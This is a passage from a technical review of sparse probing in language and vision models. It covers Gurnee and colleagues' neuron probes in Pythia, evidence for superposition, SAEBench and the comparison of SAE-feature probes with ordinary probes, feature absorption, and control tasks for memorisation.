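where $\mu_{v,S}$ and $\Sigma_{v,S}$ are the full mean and covariance with the entries for all other units deleted. One fit therefore serves every set. Each value has its own covariance, so the boundary can curve, and such a probe could read the neuron described earlier that is near 0 on French text and at $\pm1$ elsewhere. This also means that its unit counts are not directly comparable with $k$ for a linear probe.

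Across 36 languages, using more than about 35 BERT units brought little further improvement. For fastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, the number was about 10. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues preferred mutual information to accuracy as a score, partly because their probe's 65% accuracy on Latin was no better than always guessing the most common value. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) points out that, under the Gaussian assumption, the estimated information sometimes falls when a unit is added to the set. True mutual information cannot fall when a unit is added, so the Gaussian must fit some units badly.

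In convolutional networks, predicting most concepts took several channels. In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) used over 60,000 images with labels for 1,197 concepts, from colours to objects and scenes. For 682 concepts the labels mark individual pixels, so a probe can predict where in the image the concept is. They mapped where each channel's activation was in its top 0.5%, and trained the probe to weight and sum these maps. The score is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap, divided by the area they cover together.

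In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an image classifier, a weighted sum of channels did at least as well as the best single channel for 75.7% of the concepts. Most of the exceptions had few training images or were very small objects. Scores peaked when the sum used about 8 channels for materials and object parts, 16 for whole objects and 128 for colours. About 15% of the channels in the first layer were the best choice for at least 20 concepts each. Some sharing is unavoidable because that layer has 64 channels for 682 concepts.

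Fong and Vedaldi also criticise judging a channel by the images that activate it most. In many dog images, the best channel for "dog" did not overlap with the dog at all, often because its activation never reached the threshold.

### Over 100 concepts in seven language models

Gurnee and colleagues asked the same question about the MLP neurons of transformers. They used seven of the Pythia models, which the research group EleutherAI trained at different sizes on the same text in the same order.

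| Concepts | Number | Source of the labels | Positive examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language of a passage | 9 | Europarl | 11% |
| Programming language | 9 | Automatic recogniser, on GitHub files | 11% |
| Type of document (patent, email and so on) | 9 | Sections of the training corpus | 11% |
| Two-word phrases | 21 | Exact matches | 20% |
| Grammar | 67 | Annotated sentences | 20% |
| Capitals, digits and spacing | 11 | Pattern matching | 26% |
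| Parts of LaTeX documents | 14 | Pattern matching | 26% |
| Facts about people | 17 | Wikidata | 17–50% |

Many of the design choices were meant to remove shortcuts. For the two-word phrases, Gurnee and colleagues began with the thousand most common pairs and dropped those in which one word strongly predicts the other. They kept 21 pairs, such as "social security", whose meaning differs from the meanings of the separate words. For each phrase, they used 2,000 snippets that end with it, 4,000 that end with its first word and then a different word, and 4,000 that end with a different word and then its second word. The probe reads only the last token, and recognising one of the two words is not enough to classify the snippets correctly.

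For facts about people, the probe uses only the surname, since a first name often reveals gender. No name appears more than three times, which makes it harder for the probe to score well by using neurons that respond to particular people. For verb tense, all the negative examples are verbs too. For programming languages, the probe skips the first 50 tokens of each file, which often contain licence text.

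The Europarl passages are all parliamentary proceedings, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a probe could still pick up style or topic instead of language. The probes were least accurate on HTML and XML files, which contain a lot of plain text.

### "Social security" in three neurons

For the two-word phrases, many single neurons separated the positive and negative snippets almost perfectly. On a wider sample of text, these neurons also activated on a huge variety of unrelated phrases. The "prime factors" neuron is one of them. Across 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on a fragment of German words beginning with "Schönhe", so someone who looked only at those examples would have given the neuron an entirely different label.

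A few such neurons can still identify a phrase together. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in the same layer that activate on "social security" and mostly do not activate when only one of the two words is present. Each also activates on many other phrases, sometimes more strongly, but the sum of the three activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens the researchers observed.

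The sum works because few other phrases activate more than one of the neurons. In an invented example, suppose each of the three neurons has an activation of 1 on "social security" and up to 2 on some other phrases, and no other phrase activates more than one of them. The sum is then 3 for "social security" and at most 2 for anything else, so a threshold of 2.5 always separates them. A threshold on a single neuron would fail because some other phrases activate it more strongly than "social security" does.

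Two-word phrases suit this scheme well because only one can end at a given token. In the earlier toy case, a French legal text activated the same neurons as chess commentary, but that confusion can occur only when two concepts are present at once.

Gurnee and colleagues also looked for signs of superposition in the weights. Their argument starts from an idealised model that stores $n$ phrases in only two numbers. Each phrase gets a point on a circle of radius $\alpha$, and the points are equally spaced. To test whether phrase $j$ is the one stored, the model takes the dot product of the stored point with the point for $j$, adds a bias $b$ and applies ReLU. If the stored phrase is $i$, the value before the ReLU is

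$$\alpha^2\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi(i-j)}{n}\right)+b.$$

This should be 1 when $j=i$ and no more than 0 otherwise. The nearest neighbours on the circle are the hardest to exclude, and setting their value to exactly 0 gives

$$\alpha^2=\frac{1}{1-\cos(2\pi/n)},\qquad b=-\alpha^2\cos(2\pi/n).$$

Storing more phrases takes larger weights and a more negative bias. With 5 phrases, $\alpha$ is about 1.2 and $b$ is about $-0.45$, compared with about 22.5 and $-506$ with 100 phrases. Measurements of the product of weight size and bias for every neuron set the early layers apart in the way the model predicts. These results suggest that roughly the first quarter of the MLP layers uses much more superposition than the rest.

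The weight pattern is weaker evidence than the "social security" result. The idealised model describes how to store concepts in a small space and has as many neurons as phrases, whereas the claim is about neurons that each serve several phrases. Gurnee and colleagues call the pattern suggestive and accept that it might have another cause.

### Neurons for French and for Go code

The researchers expected to find neurons dedicated to properties of a whole passage, such as its language. These properties matter for many tokens, so a network might benefit from dedicating a neuron to each to avoid interference. The probes did find single neurons that each activate almost only in one context, such as French text, Go code, or US patent documents.

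These probes use activations averaged over a passage, which cannot distinguish a neuron that responds to French from one that responds only to French nouns. Gurnee and colleagues therefore also recorded activations on every token and compared the same token across contexts. Many programming languages use the word "return", and one neuron in the seventh layer of the one-billion-parameter model activates on it in Go code but not in other programming languages. Part of this neuron's role may be to distinguish between uses of the same token.

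The labels "French" and "Go" are still approximate. The French neuron also activates in English text on French names and on words strongly associated with France. Many of the code neurons do not activate on code comments, which are usually plain English. Gurnee and colleagues think that each of these neurons responds to only one concept (is monosemantic), but they stress that this is hard to prove, because a neuron might also respond to something so rare that a random sample would miss it.

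### How the number of neurons changes with model size

For every concept, Gurnee and colleagues trained probes with $k$ from 256 down to 1 and compared the seven models. On average, larger models needed fewer neurons for the same F1, but the pattern varied between types of concept:

- Programming languages and facts about people became predictable from fewer neurons as models grew.
- Parts of speech and two-word phrases changed surprisingly little.
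- For some of the simplest properties of spelling and spacing, the smallest models needed the fewest neurons.

They explain this with two opposing tendencies. Larger models learn rarer concepts, so a neuron for a particular fact may appear only above a certain size. But larger models can also split a broad concept into narrower ones. A small model may have one neuron for words in capitals, while a large one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and shouting in internet posts. A probe for "all capitals" then needs more neurons in the larger model, even though it represents capitalized text in more detail.

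Part of the average trend may arise because larger models have more neurons to choose from. The score comes from the best layer, and the best of the largest model's 524,288 neurons would probably predict a concept better than the best of the smallest model's 12,288, even if neither model had a neuron dedicated to that concept.

### Concepts without a small set of neurons

Gurnee and colleagues hoped to find a neuron for falsehood, using a dataset of factual statements with true and false endings, but their probes needed about 1,024 neurons to reach 90% accuracy. That number may reflect the method more than the model. If they applied their usual filter, which keeps 1,024 neurons per layer, the probe was using every available neuron, and accuracy might have kept rising with more neurons.

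Word beginnings and endings, such as prefixes and suffixes, were also hard to predict from a few neurons, although dense probes did fairly well. Gurnee and colleagues think that using neurons for these would add little, since the token's starting vector already contains the information.

### How the examples shape the result

The negative examples determine which labels a probe can rule out. The politician probe described earlier was hypothetical, but a similar problem arose with athletes. The probes found neurons that seemed to respond to basketball players, baseball players and so on. When Gurnee and colleagues averaged each neuron's activation over every token in the vocabulary, they found that most of the neurons responded to anything about the sport. The neuron for ice hockey players looked more like a neuron for Canada. The negative examples for hockey were players of four other sports,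 so a neuron for Canada could separate the groups well enough to be selected.

Randomly chosen negative examples cause a different problem, because they rarely include the cases most likely to be confused with the concept. When Gurnee and colleagues probed for the titles of scientific papers, one neuron reached an F1 above 0.95, but fewer than half of its activations were on titles and the rest were on section headings.

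An invented example shows how both results can be true. Suppose a million tokens of text contain 2,000 tokens in titles and 3,000 in section headings, and a neuron activates on all of these and nothing else. The probing dataset contains the 2,000 title tokens and 6,000 random tokens from outside titles. Only about 18 of the random tokens will come from headings, so precision is $2{,}000/2{,}018\approx0.99$ and F1 is above 0.99. Over the full text, precision is $2{,}000/5{,}000=0.40$ and F1 is 0.57. The scores differ because the probing dataset has only 3 negatives per title token, while the full text has 499. A researcher who thought of headings in advance could add them as negatives, but otherwise would need to look at what activates the neuron in ordinary text.

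Even with good examples, the model's categories may not match the researcher's. In the largest model, a probe for passive verbs and a probe for verbs each selected a neuron that fits no standard grammatical category. The passive-verb neuron activates on every passive verb but also on neighbouring prepositions and some past participles, so it had high recall and low precision. The verb neuron activates on most verbs, especially infinitives, but not on passive ones, so it had high precision and low recall.

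A neuron's output weights can help refine its label. For neurons that activate on punctuation at the end of a sentence, Gurnee and colleagues multiplied the output weights by the matrix that turns the residual stream into next-token predictions. The neurons raise the probability of most capitalised tokens and lower that of most lower-case ones, which fits the start of a new sentence. The lower-case tokens whose probability they raise most include "amazon" and "wordpress", which suggests that the neurons also help predict web addresses, where a full stop comes before a lower-case name.

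### When one neuron is not enough

Suppose a concept is hard to predict from one neuron but easy from three. As the section on selection explained, this can mean superposition, a union of narrower concepts or an intersection of broader ones. Precision and recall for each neuron alone help to narrow down the possibilities:

| Explanation | Neurons active on a positive example | Each neuron alone | What else activates each neuron |
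|---|---|---|---|
| Union ("athlete" from one neuron per sport) | Usually one | High precision, low recall | Little |
| Intersection ("living", "female", "plays soccer") | All three | High recall, low precision | Examples with one clear theme |
| Superposition ("social security") | All three | High recall, low precision | Unrelated phrases |

All the phrase neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found had higher recall than precision, which makes a union unlikely. This pattern does not distinguish an intersection from superposition, which differ only in the last column. For "social security", the obvious intersection would be one neuron for "social" as the previous word and another for "security" as the current word. The negative snippets test for this because each contains one of the words without the other, and the three neurons are mostly inactive on them. This result and the variety of other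 phrases that activate the neurons make superposition the better explanation.

Other cases are harder to judge, because someone has to notice any clear theme in the other activations, and the same neuron could take part in both superposition and an intersection. Each probe also uses only one layer, so it cannot combine a neuron for "female" with a neuron for "plays soccer" if they are in different layers.

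### Newer models

Gurnee and colleagues noted in 2023 that their largest model was less than a tenth the size of the leading models. Few studies have since fitted sparse probes to the neurons of newer models, and they mostly cover narrower sets of concepts. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) reports that small sets of neurons in Gemma 3 4B predict hallucinated answers on several datasets, although the selected neurons are not unique. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) finds information about expected reward in a small set of hidden-state units. In *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025), probes on the residual-stream coordinates of Gemma-2-2B needed more units than probes on SAE features, which levelled off at around 10, as expected given that the architecture does not favour those coordinates.

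Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) ran the broadest recent test, in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it learns to imitate an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, using a few active features at a time. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared transcoder features with the neurons of the same layers in models from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.2 families. They kept only the strongest neuron activations for each token and counted a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units. On 113 yes-or-no tasks, sparse probes on neurons did at least as well as probes on transcoder features in every model.

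Transcoders consistently won only on the two-word phrases from Gurnee and colleagues, so Shabalin and Piotrowski extended the test to 1,500 phrases. The neurons still had a mean AUC of 0.988, slightly behind the transcoders. But the text that most activated each selected unit contained the phrase for 75.6% of the transcoder features and almost none of the neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that a sparse probe can be highly accurate even when the selected unit does not represent the concept.

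The two results are compatible because the phrases are rare. An AUC of 0.988 means a random negative example scores higher than a random positive one 1.2% of the time. If ordinary text resembled the benchmark's negatives, an average of about 12,000 tokens in every million would score higher than a random occurrence of the phrase. A phrase that occurs ten times in those million tokens would hardly ever be among the top activations.

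Neurons that fail this check may still help represent the phrase. The three "social security" neurons would probably fail it too, since each can activate more strongly on other phrases, yet their sum identifies "social security" almost perfectly. The check does show that single neurons dedicated to a phrase are very rare in these models. They were more common in Gemma 4 26B A4B, where the neurons passed the check for 20.1% of phrases. This mixture-of-experts model divides its MLP layers into many blocks and uses only some of them for each token. Such models have many more neurons, so more of them might be free to represent individual phrases.

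## Benchmarks that use sparse autoencoder features as the units

Because many neurons are polysemantic, researchers looked for better units, and features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) became the most popular choice. But nobody has the correct list of a language model's features, so it is hard to tell whether an SAE has found them. Low reconstruction error and high sparsity don't show that it has. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) points out that an SAE with unlimited features could reconstruct everything perfectly with one active feature at a time and still explain nothing.

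Sparse probing can use labeled text to test whether a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has isolated known concepts. The SAE is trained without labels for concepts such as French. If a probe can still identify French text from a single SAE feature, the SAE has isolated something close to that concept. Gao and colleagues adapted sparse probing for this purpose in 2024. Gurnee and colleagues had used probes to learn about a language model, whereas this benchmark keeps the model and the concepts fixed and scores the SAE.

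### The SAEBench score

SAEBench is a suite of eight evaluations, one of which is sparse probing. It has 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets, which cover professions in short biographies, Amazon reviews, languages in Europarl, programming languages on GitHub and topics of news articles. Each task has 4,000 training texts and 1,000 test texts, cut to 128 tokens. The procedure for each task is:

1. Run the texts through the language model and encode the activations at every token with the SAE.
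2. Average each feature over the tokens of a text.
3. Rank the features by mean difference on the training texts and keep the top $k$.
4. Fit a logistic regression on those $k$ features and measure its accuracy on the test texts.

Karvonen and colleagues use $k=1$, 2 and 5, and concentrate on $k=1$. Scoring an SAE with 16,000 features takes about three minutes after a one-off set-up of 15 minutes, and this speed helps explain why the method became standard.

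Over 200 SAEs of seven designs, trained on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M, scored within a narrow range, and the scores differed little between designs, sizes or levels of sparsity. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and narrow features in nested groups, did best in the usual range of 40 to 200 active features per token. At $k=1$, however, the highest scores came from SAEs of the original ReLU design with more than 200 active features per token, which is denser than most researchers want.

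Every SAE clearly outperformed a probe on individual residual-stream coordinates, but that probe is a weak baseline, scoring 0.65 at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. For comparison, probing the residual stream of Pythia-1B gave 94% accuracy, and still 84% when the model had random weights.

### Noise and random features

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran the benchmark five times on one SAE with 65,000 features, changing only the random seed. The average accuracy was 0.722 at $k=1$ and 0.852 at $k=5$. If $s$ is the standard deviation between runs, two SAEs that each get a single run must differ by about

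$$t_{0.025,\,4}\; s\sqrt2\approx 3.93\,s$$

before the difference is reliable at the 95% level. At $k=1$, $s$ was 0.009, so the threshold is about 0.035.

The gain from one feature to five is 0.13, far above the noise, so one feature is often not enough for these tasks. The score is less reliable for comparing similar SAEs. When Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE three times each, a different variant had the best $k=1$ score each time. A newer version of the score, with 113 datasets instead of five, has much less noise ($s=0.001$ at $k=1$). Chanin rates it the most reliable measure in the audit, but variants of the same design are still hard to tell apart with it.

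In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained three kinds of control SAE, each with some parts held at or near random values. The first fixed every feature's decoder vector, the second fixed the encoder weights, and the third let the decoder vectors move but kept their cosine similarity with their random starting values at 0.8 or more. The controls scored 0.69 on sparse probing, compared with 0.72 for fully trained SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that a good score is not enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

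I would put less weight on the third control, because it leaves a lot of room for learning.

A vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting value can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that starting value, since $0.8^2+0.6^2=1$. The best of 73,728 random vectors (the number of features in these SAEs) would typically reach a cosine of only about 0.09 with a given direction in Gemma-2-2B's residual stream. Holding the encoder fixed is a harsher test for probing, because the probe uses only the encoder's output.

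### SAE probes against ordinary probes

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether researchers can train better probes with SAE features than without them. They collected 113 yes-or-no datasets for tasks such as recognising spam, front-page headlines or the names of basketball players. They probed layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, where ordinary probes did best, using only the activations at the last token of each text.

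Each SAE probe was a logistic regression with an $L_1$ penalty, fitted to the $k$ features whose mean activations differed most between the classes. The probes used $k=16$ for interpretability and $k=128$ for accuracy, and the SAEs had about 16,000, 131,000 or 1 million features. The baselines were five ordinary methods that could use the whole layer: logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

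If they had tried many SAE probes and reported the best test score, some would have won by luck. Instead, they imitated a researcher who has to choose a method before seeing the test data:

1. Train all the ordinary probes, choose the one with the highest AUC on validation data, and record its AUC on test data.
2. Add the SAE probes to the candidates and choose again in the same way.
3. Subtract the first test AUC from the second to get the benefit of having SAE probes available.

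With up to 1,024 training examples per dataset, this rule chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test AUC fell slightly. Adding an option can lower test AUC because validation scores are noisy. Suppose logistic regression scores 0.92 on both validation and test data, while an SAE probe scores 0.93 on validation and 0.91 on test. The rule chooses the SAE probe, and test AUC is 0.01 lower than it would have been with logistic regression. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that adding several SAE probes at once makes such mistakes more likely, but SAE probes also did worse in their direct comparison of the best probe of each kind.

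They expected SAE features to help most when the training data was poor, since a probe with concept-like inputs should need fewer examples. So they cut the training set to as few as two examples, varied the share of positives from 5% to 95%, and flipped up to half of the labels. On average, SAE probes brought no improvement in any of these conditions, and the same was true on Llama-3.1-8B. On eight datasets where the test texts differed systematically from the training texts, for example by being in another language, SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression.

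This is compatible with the SAEBench results. SAE features are much better than residual coordinates when a probe can read only a few units, but an ordinary probe can read all of them.

Pooling over tokens initially made SAE probes look better. Anthropic researchers reported in 2024 that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones on a synthetic bioweapons dataset when both used each unit's maximum activation over all tokens (max-pooling). Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 of their datasets with $k=128$. SAE probes that read only the last token beat ordinary probes 2.2% of the time, and max-pooling raised this to 19.6%.

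However, the ordinary probes in this comparison still read only the last token. Taking the maximum of each residual coordinate would not have helped them much, because those coordinates mean little individually. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore gave them a learned form of pooling, with the score

$$\sum_t \alpha_t\,(h_t\cdot v),\qquad \alpha_t=\frac{e^{h_t\cdot q}}{\sum_{s} e^{h_s\cdot q}},$$

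where $h_t$ is the activation vector at token $t$. The vector $q$ determines how much each token counts, and $v$ determines what it contributes. With this option available, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%. The three percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46, so some of the 60 datasets seem to be missing from the count, and the fall from 19.6% to 8.7% amounts to about five datasets.

### "Living room" and a full stop

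In one of the datasets, the task is to predict whether a text contains the phrase "living room". A single feature from the SAE with 131,000 features did this with an AUC of 0.99, and its automatically generated description mentions living rooms and parlours. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the test texts into French, the feature's AUC fell to 0.64. They then translated the phrase into 15 languages and found that the feature was most active on the English version and inactive on the French one.

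So the feature responds to an English phrase, and "living room" as a concept is too broad a label. The original held-out test could not reveal this because its texts were also in English. The other seven features in the probe were not the main problem, since removing them raised its AUC on the French texts by only 0.024.

In a second case, a feature exposed a flaw in a dataset for telling human writing from ChatGPT text. The feature separated the two with an AUC of 0.82, but it is mainly active on full stops and other punctuation. Kantamneni and colleagues looked at the last token of each text and found that the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones more often ended in a space, so the feature had picked up an accidental difference in formatting. An ordinary probe can reveal the same flaw. Their logistic regression was also most active on punctuation when they ran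 it over 2.8 million tokens of general text.

Even a near-perfect score can come from an accidental correlation. One feature had an AUC of about 0.99 on three tasks about news topics, and 1.00 on a task about whether a text is short. Kantamneni and colleagues list it as a spurious feature that classifies texts by their length.

### Feature splitting and absorption

Feature splitting happens when an SAE has several narrow features instead of one broad one. For example, it might have one feature for words that start with a capital S and another for words that start with a lower-case s. Wider SAEs tend to split concepts more.

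In feature absorption, a broad feature fails to activate on some of its examples because a narrower feature activates instead. This happens when one concept implies another, as "pig" implies "mammal". Chanin and others described absorption in *A is for Absorption* (2024), and Karvonen and colleagues included a measure of it in SAEBench.

Suppose that every word for a mammal adds a direction $m$ to the activations, and that "pig" also adds a direction $p$. Both have length 1 and they are at right angles. An SAE with separate features for the two directions rebuilds the activation for "pig" as

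$$m+p = 1\cdot m+1\cdot p,$$

which takes two active features with a total activation of 2. If the decoder vector of the pig feature is instead $(m+p)/\sqrt2$, that feature can do the job alone, with an activation of $\sqrt2\approx1.41$. Both versions reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the second is sparser, so training favours it. The result is a "mammal" feature that is active on every mammal except pigs.

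SAEBench tests for both problems using the first letters of tokens, where the correct answer is always known. For each letter, it trains $k$-sparse probes with $k$ up to 10. The feature chosen at $k=1$ is the main feature for the letter. If adding the next feature raises F1 by more than 0.03, SAEBench counts that feature as a split and adds it to the main features. For example, if one feature detected capital S and another detected lower-case s, and the two were equally common, F1 would rise from 0.67 at $k=1$ to 1 at $k=2$, so the second feature would count as a split.

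This rule can miss absorption. If a feature is active on 95% of the words that start with S and on nothing else, its F1 is 0.974. No additional feature can raise that by more than 0.026, so the features active on the other 5% never count as splits.

To find them, SAEBench also trains a dense probe on the residual stream, which gives a direction $u$ for "starts with S". A feature with activation $z_i$ and decoder vector $d_i$ contributes $z_i\,d_i\cdot u$ along this direction. If the main features account for less of the direction than the activation itself contains, the benchmark looks for other features that contribute to it. The absorption score for the token is

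$$\frac{C_{\text{other}}}{C_{\text{other}}+C_{\text{main}}},$$

where $C_{\text{main}}$ and $C_{\text{other}}$ are the total contributions of the main and the absorbing features. If the main feature contributes 0.2 on the word "snake" and a snake feature contributes 0.8, the score is 0.8. The benchmark averages this over all the test tokens that the dense probe classifies correctly.

Absorption got worse in every SAE design as width increased, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs. Absorption is a serious problem for anyone who interprets a selected feature by reading the texts that activate it, because those texts do not include the examples the feature misses.

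### Whether the same features recur

Two SAEs trained on the same language model often find different features, though they should find roughly the same ones if those features reflect how the model represents concepts. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) cites a comparison by Paulo and Belrose in which two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points shared only about 30% of their features.

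Probe scores are a poor guide to how much data an SAE was trained on. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with SAEs trained on 500 million. Probe accuracy with a single feature ($k=1$) changed little. For instance, one ReLU SAE on Gemma-2-2B scored 0.791 after 5 million tokens and 0.808 after 500 million.

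They then paired the features of the smaller-data and larger-data SAEs. A pair counted as the same feature if matching by encoder and matching by decoder gave the same partner, with a cosine similarity above 0.7 for both. For BatchTopK SAEs, which directly limit the number of active features, 2% of the features passed this test after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million. For ReLU SAEs, the figures were 28% and 47%. The experiment shows that SAEs with similar probe scores can have largely different features. It doesn't measure the effect of the random starting point, because the SAEs differed in their amount of training data.

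The scores can agree because they depend on so few features. With $k=1$, the 35 tasks in SAEBench use at most 35 features, about 0.05% of an SAE with 65,536. The others could change without affecting the score. The selected features could change too, since two different features may predict French equally well. The SAEs may also differ less than they appear to. Delisle and Tan cite work by Gerasimov and colleagues in which the features that failed to recur still spanned much the same subspaces in each run.

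Massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates at a few token positions, are one cause of the instability. In the middle layers of the models that Delisle and Tan studied, these activations put 70% to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction. An SAE can rebuild this direction from many different combinations of features, and each training run finds a different combination.

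The features involved make up only about 1% of the total, but they dominate rankings by importance, measured by how much removing a feature raises the model's loss. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 randomly chosen features. Delisle and Tan then removed the dominant direction before training and added it back to the SAE's output afterwards. In the affected models, the share of the top 50 features that recurred rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%.

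Massive activations also inflate reconstruction scores. If one direction holds 99.9% of the variance, an SAE that reconstructs it perfectly but misses a third of the remaining variance still explains 99.97% of the total. The SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained on Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but only 67% of the variance outside the main direction.

The consequences for sparse probing are less clear. The effect was weakest in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, the main models in SAEBench and in Kantamneni and colleagues' study, and most of the important features in those models did recur. A large activation that is the same in every text also adds nothing to a mean difference, but it could if activations are first averaged over tokens and the texts differ in length. A single activation of 1,000 adds 10 to the average of a 100-token text and 20 to the average of a 50-token text.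 If the French texts were shorter, the feature could rank highly for French without having anything to do with it. SAEBench reduces this risk by ignoring the token that marks the start of a text, where massive activations often occur. That would help with Llama-3.1-8B, where leaving out the first position cut the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3%, but not with Qwen-2.5-7B, where the share stayed at 99.7%.

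### The case for a readable basis

One defense of SAEs is that probing accuracy was never their main purpose. An SAE computes its features from the same activations that an ordinary probe reads, so it cannot add information, only put it in a form that is easier to use. Kantamneni and colleagues accept that even the model's "true" features might give a probe only a mild advantage. Karvonen and colleagues describe sparse probing as a diagnostic and kept it in their benchmark knowing that simpler methods beat SAEs on several of the tasks.

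On this view, the benefit of an SAE probe is that a person can interpret the result. An ordinary probe gives one direction that mixes everything useful for the task, while an SAE probe gives a list of features that a researcher can examine separately. Public databases already contain descriptions of many of these features.

The best example comes from a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues noticed that one SAE feature often didn't match the labels and was often correct. They asked three language models to judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority verdict contradicted 25% of the labels. On the sentences with wrong labels, a probe using this feature alone did considerably better than logistic regression on the whole layer, probably because a one-feature probe is too simple to learn the labelling errors. Logistic regression could also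 find mislabelled sentences, though, so discovering the problem did not require an SAE.

Readability also depends on accurate descriptions. One feature identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

Some accuracy results are more favourable to SAE probes. Gallifant and colleagues (2025) reported that SAE probes beat ordinary ones on safety-related datasets when they pooled over tokens, used every feature and reduced each feature to on or off. However, their ordinary probes used only one token, and Kantamneni and colleagues found that reducing features to on or off made their own SAE probes worse. Delisle and Tan cite a 2025 result by Saraswatula and Klindt that is harder to attribute to a weak comparison. Rescaling the activations before training the SAEs, so that every direction had the same variance, improved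 sparse probing for two SAE designs even though it made reconstruction worse. At least part of the weakness of SAE probes may therefore come from a training objective that rewards reconstructing the directions with the most variance.

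## Tests against controls and known answers

A probe's score means little without a comparison. Researchers can compare it with scores from cases where the probe should fail, such as arbitrary labels or an untrained network, and from cases where they planted the answer themselves.

### Arbitrary labels

A probe for parts of speech could succeed by working out which word each activation vector belongs to and remembering that word's usual tag. The network would then supply only the word, and the probe would supply the grammar. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much of this a probe can do. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that each occurrence of "dog" might count as a determiner, and trained the same kind of probe to predict the random tags. They call this a control task. Most words in the test set also occur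 in the training set, so a probe that memorises well will score well. The difference is the probe's selectivity:

$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on real labels}-\text{accuracy on random labels}.$$

They probed the first layer of ELMo, a recurrent language model, using 45 tags:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, weight matrix limited to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
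| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Adding a large hidden layer to the probe raised its accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 points on the random ones. The larger probe's accuracy on the real tags is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo. Even the plain linear probe learned most of the random tags, so linearity alone does not prevent memorisation.

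Selectivity, the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task, can be hard to interpret. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task never depends on context. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same random tag, so the best solution is pure memorisation, which makes the control a poor imitation of a linguistic task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) probes a model through prompts instead of a separate classifier. Its method reached 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, but the paper's other tests indicated the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels. The network can also contribute, because a representation that makes each word easy to identify makes the random tags easy to learn.

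### How far a small k prevents memorisation

Limiting $k$ deals with most of the worry about memorisation. A dense linear probe on 10,000 units can fit any yes-or-no labelling of 1,000 words, provided that each word has a fixed activation vector and the vectors are linearly independent. A probe with $k=1$ can only choose a unit, a threshold and a direction. For 1,000 words, that allows at most

$$10{,}000\times 1{,}001\times 2\approx 2\times10^7\approx 2^{24}$$

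different labellings, out of $2^{1000}$.

The search for the best unit can still find one that matches random labels by chance. Suppose each of the 10,000 units is active on a random half of the words, and all the words are equally common. The best unit would match random labels on about 56% of the words if there were 1,000 of them, and about 70% if there were only 100. This accuracy would carry over to the test set if the same words appear there, so a control task is still worth running on a sparse probe when the concept involves few distinct words. For whole passages that never repeat, the control is uninformative because any probe would score 50% on the test set with random labels.

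The protection also weakens as $k$ grows. With 256 units, a linear probe can generally fit any labelling of 257 words, even if the units are fixed in advance.

Gurnee and colleagues argue that a sparse probe has too little capacity to memorise patterns that accompany the concept, so it gives a more reliable signal of whether the network represents the concept and uses it downstream. The argument about memorisation is sound for small $k$. If one threshold separates the classes on new examples, the unit's activation already distinguishes them and the probe adds almost nothing. But the probe's size does not affect what later layers do with the unit. A small probe can also pick a unit that responds to something correlated with the concept, as the hockey probe did when it found a neuron for Canada.

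### Random mixtures of neurons

A single neuron that predicts a concept well might be unremarkable if any direction in the layer predicts it equally well. To test this on their two-word phrases, Gurnee and colleagues multiplied a layer's activations by a random square matrix, so that each new coordinate was a random mixture of all the neurons. They trained one-unit probes on the 100 coordinates with the largest mean differences and recorded the 50 best held-out F1 scores. They repeated this with five random matrices and did the same with the original neurons.

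The comparison is fair because a random square matrix $R$ is almost certainly invertible. A dense probe can undo the mixing:

$$w^\top a=(R^{-\top}w)^\top(Ra).$$

The mixtures therefore contain exactly the same information as the neurons, and a difference at $k=1$ can only come from the choice of axes.

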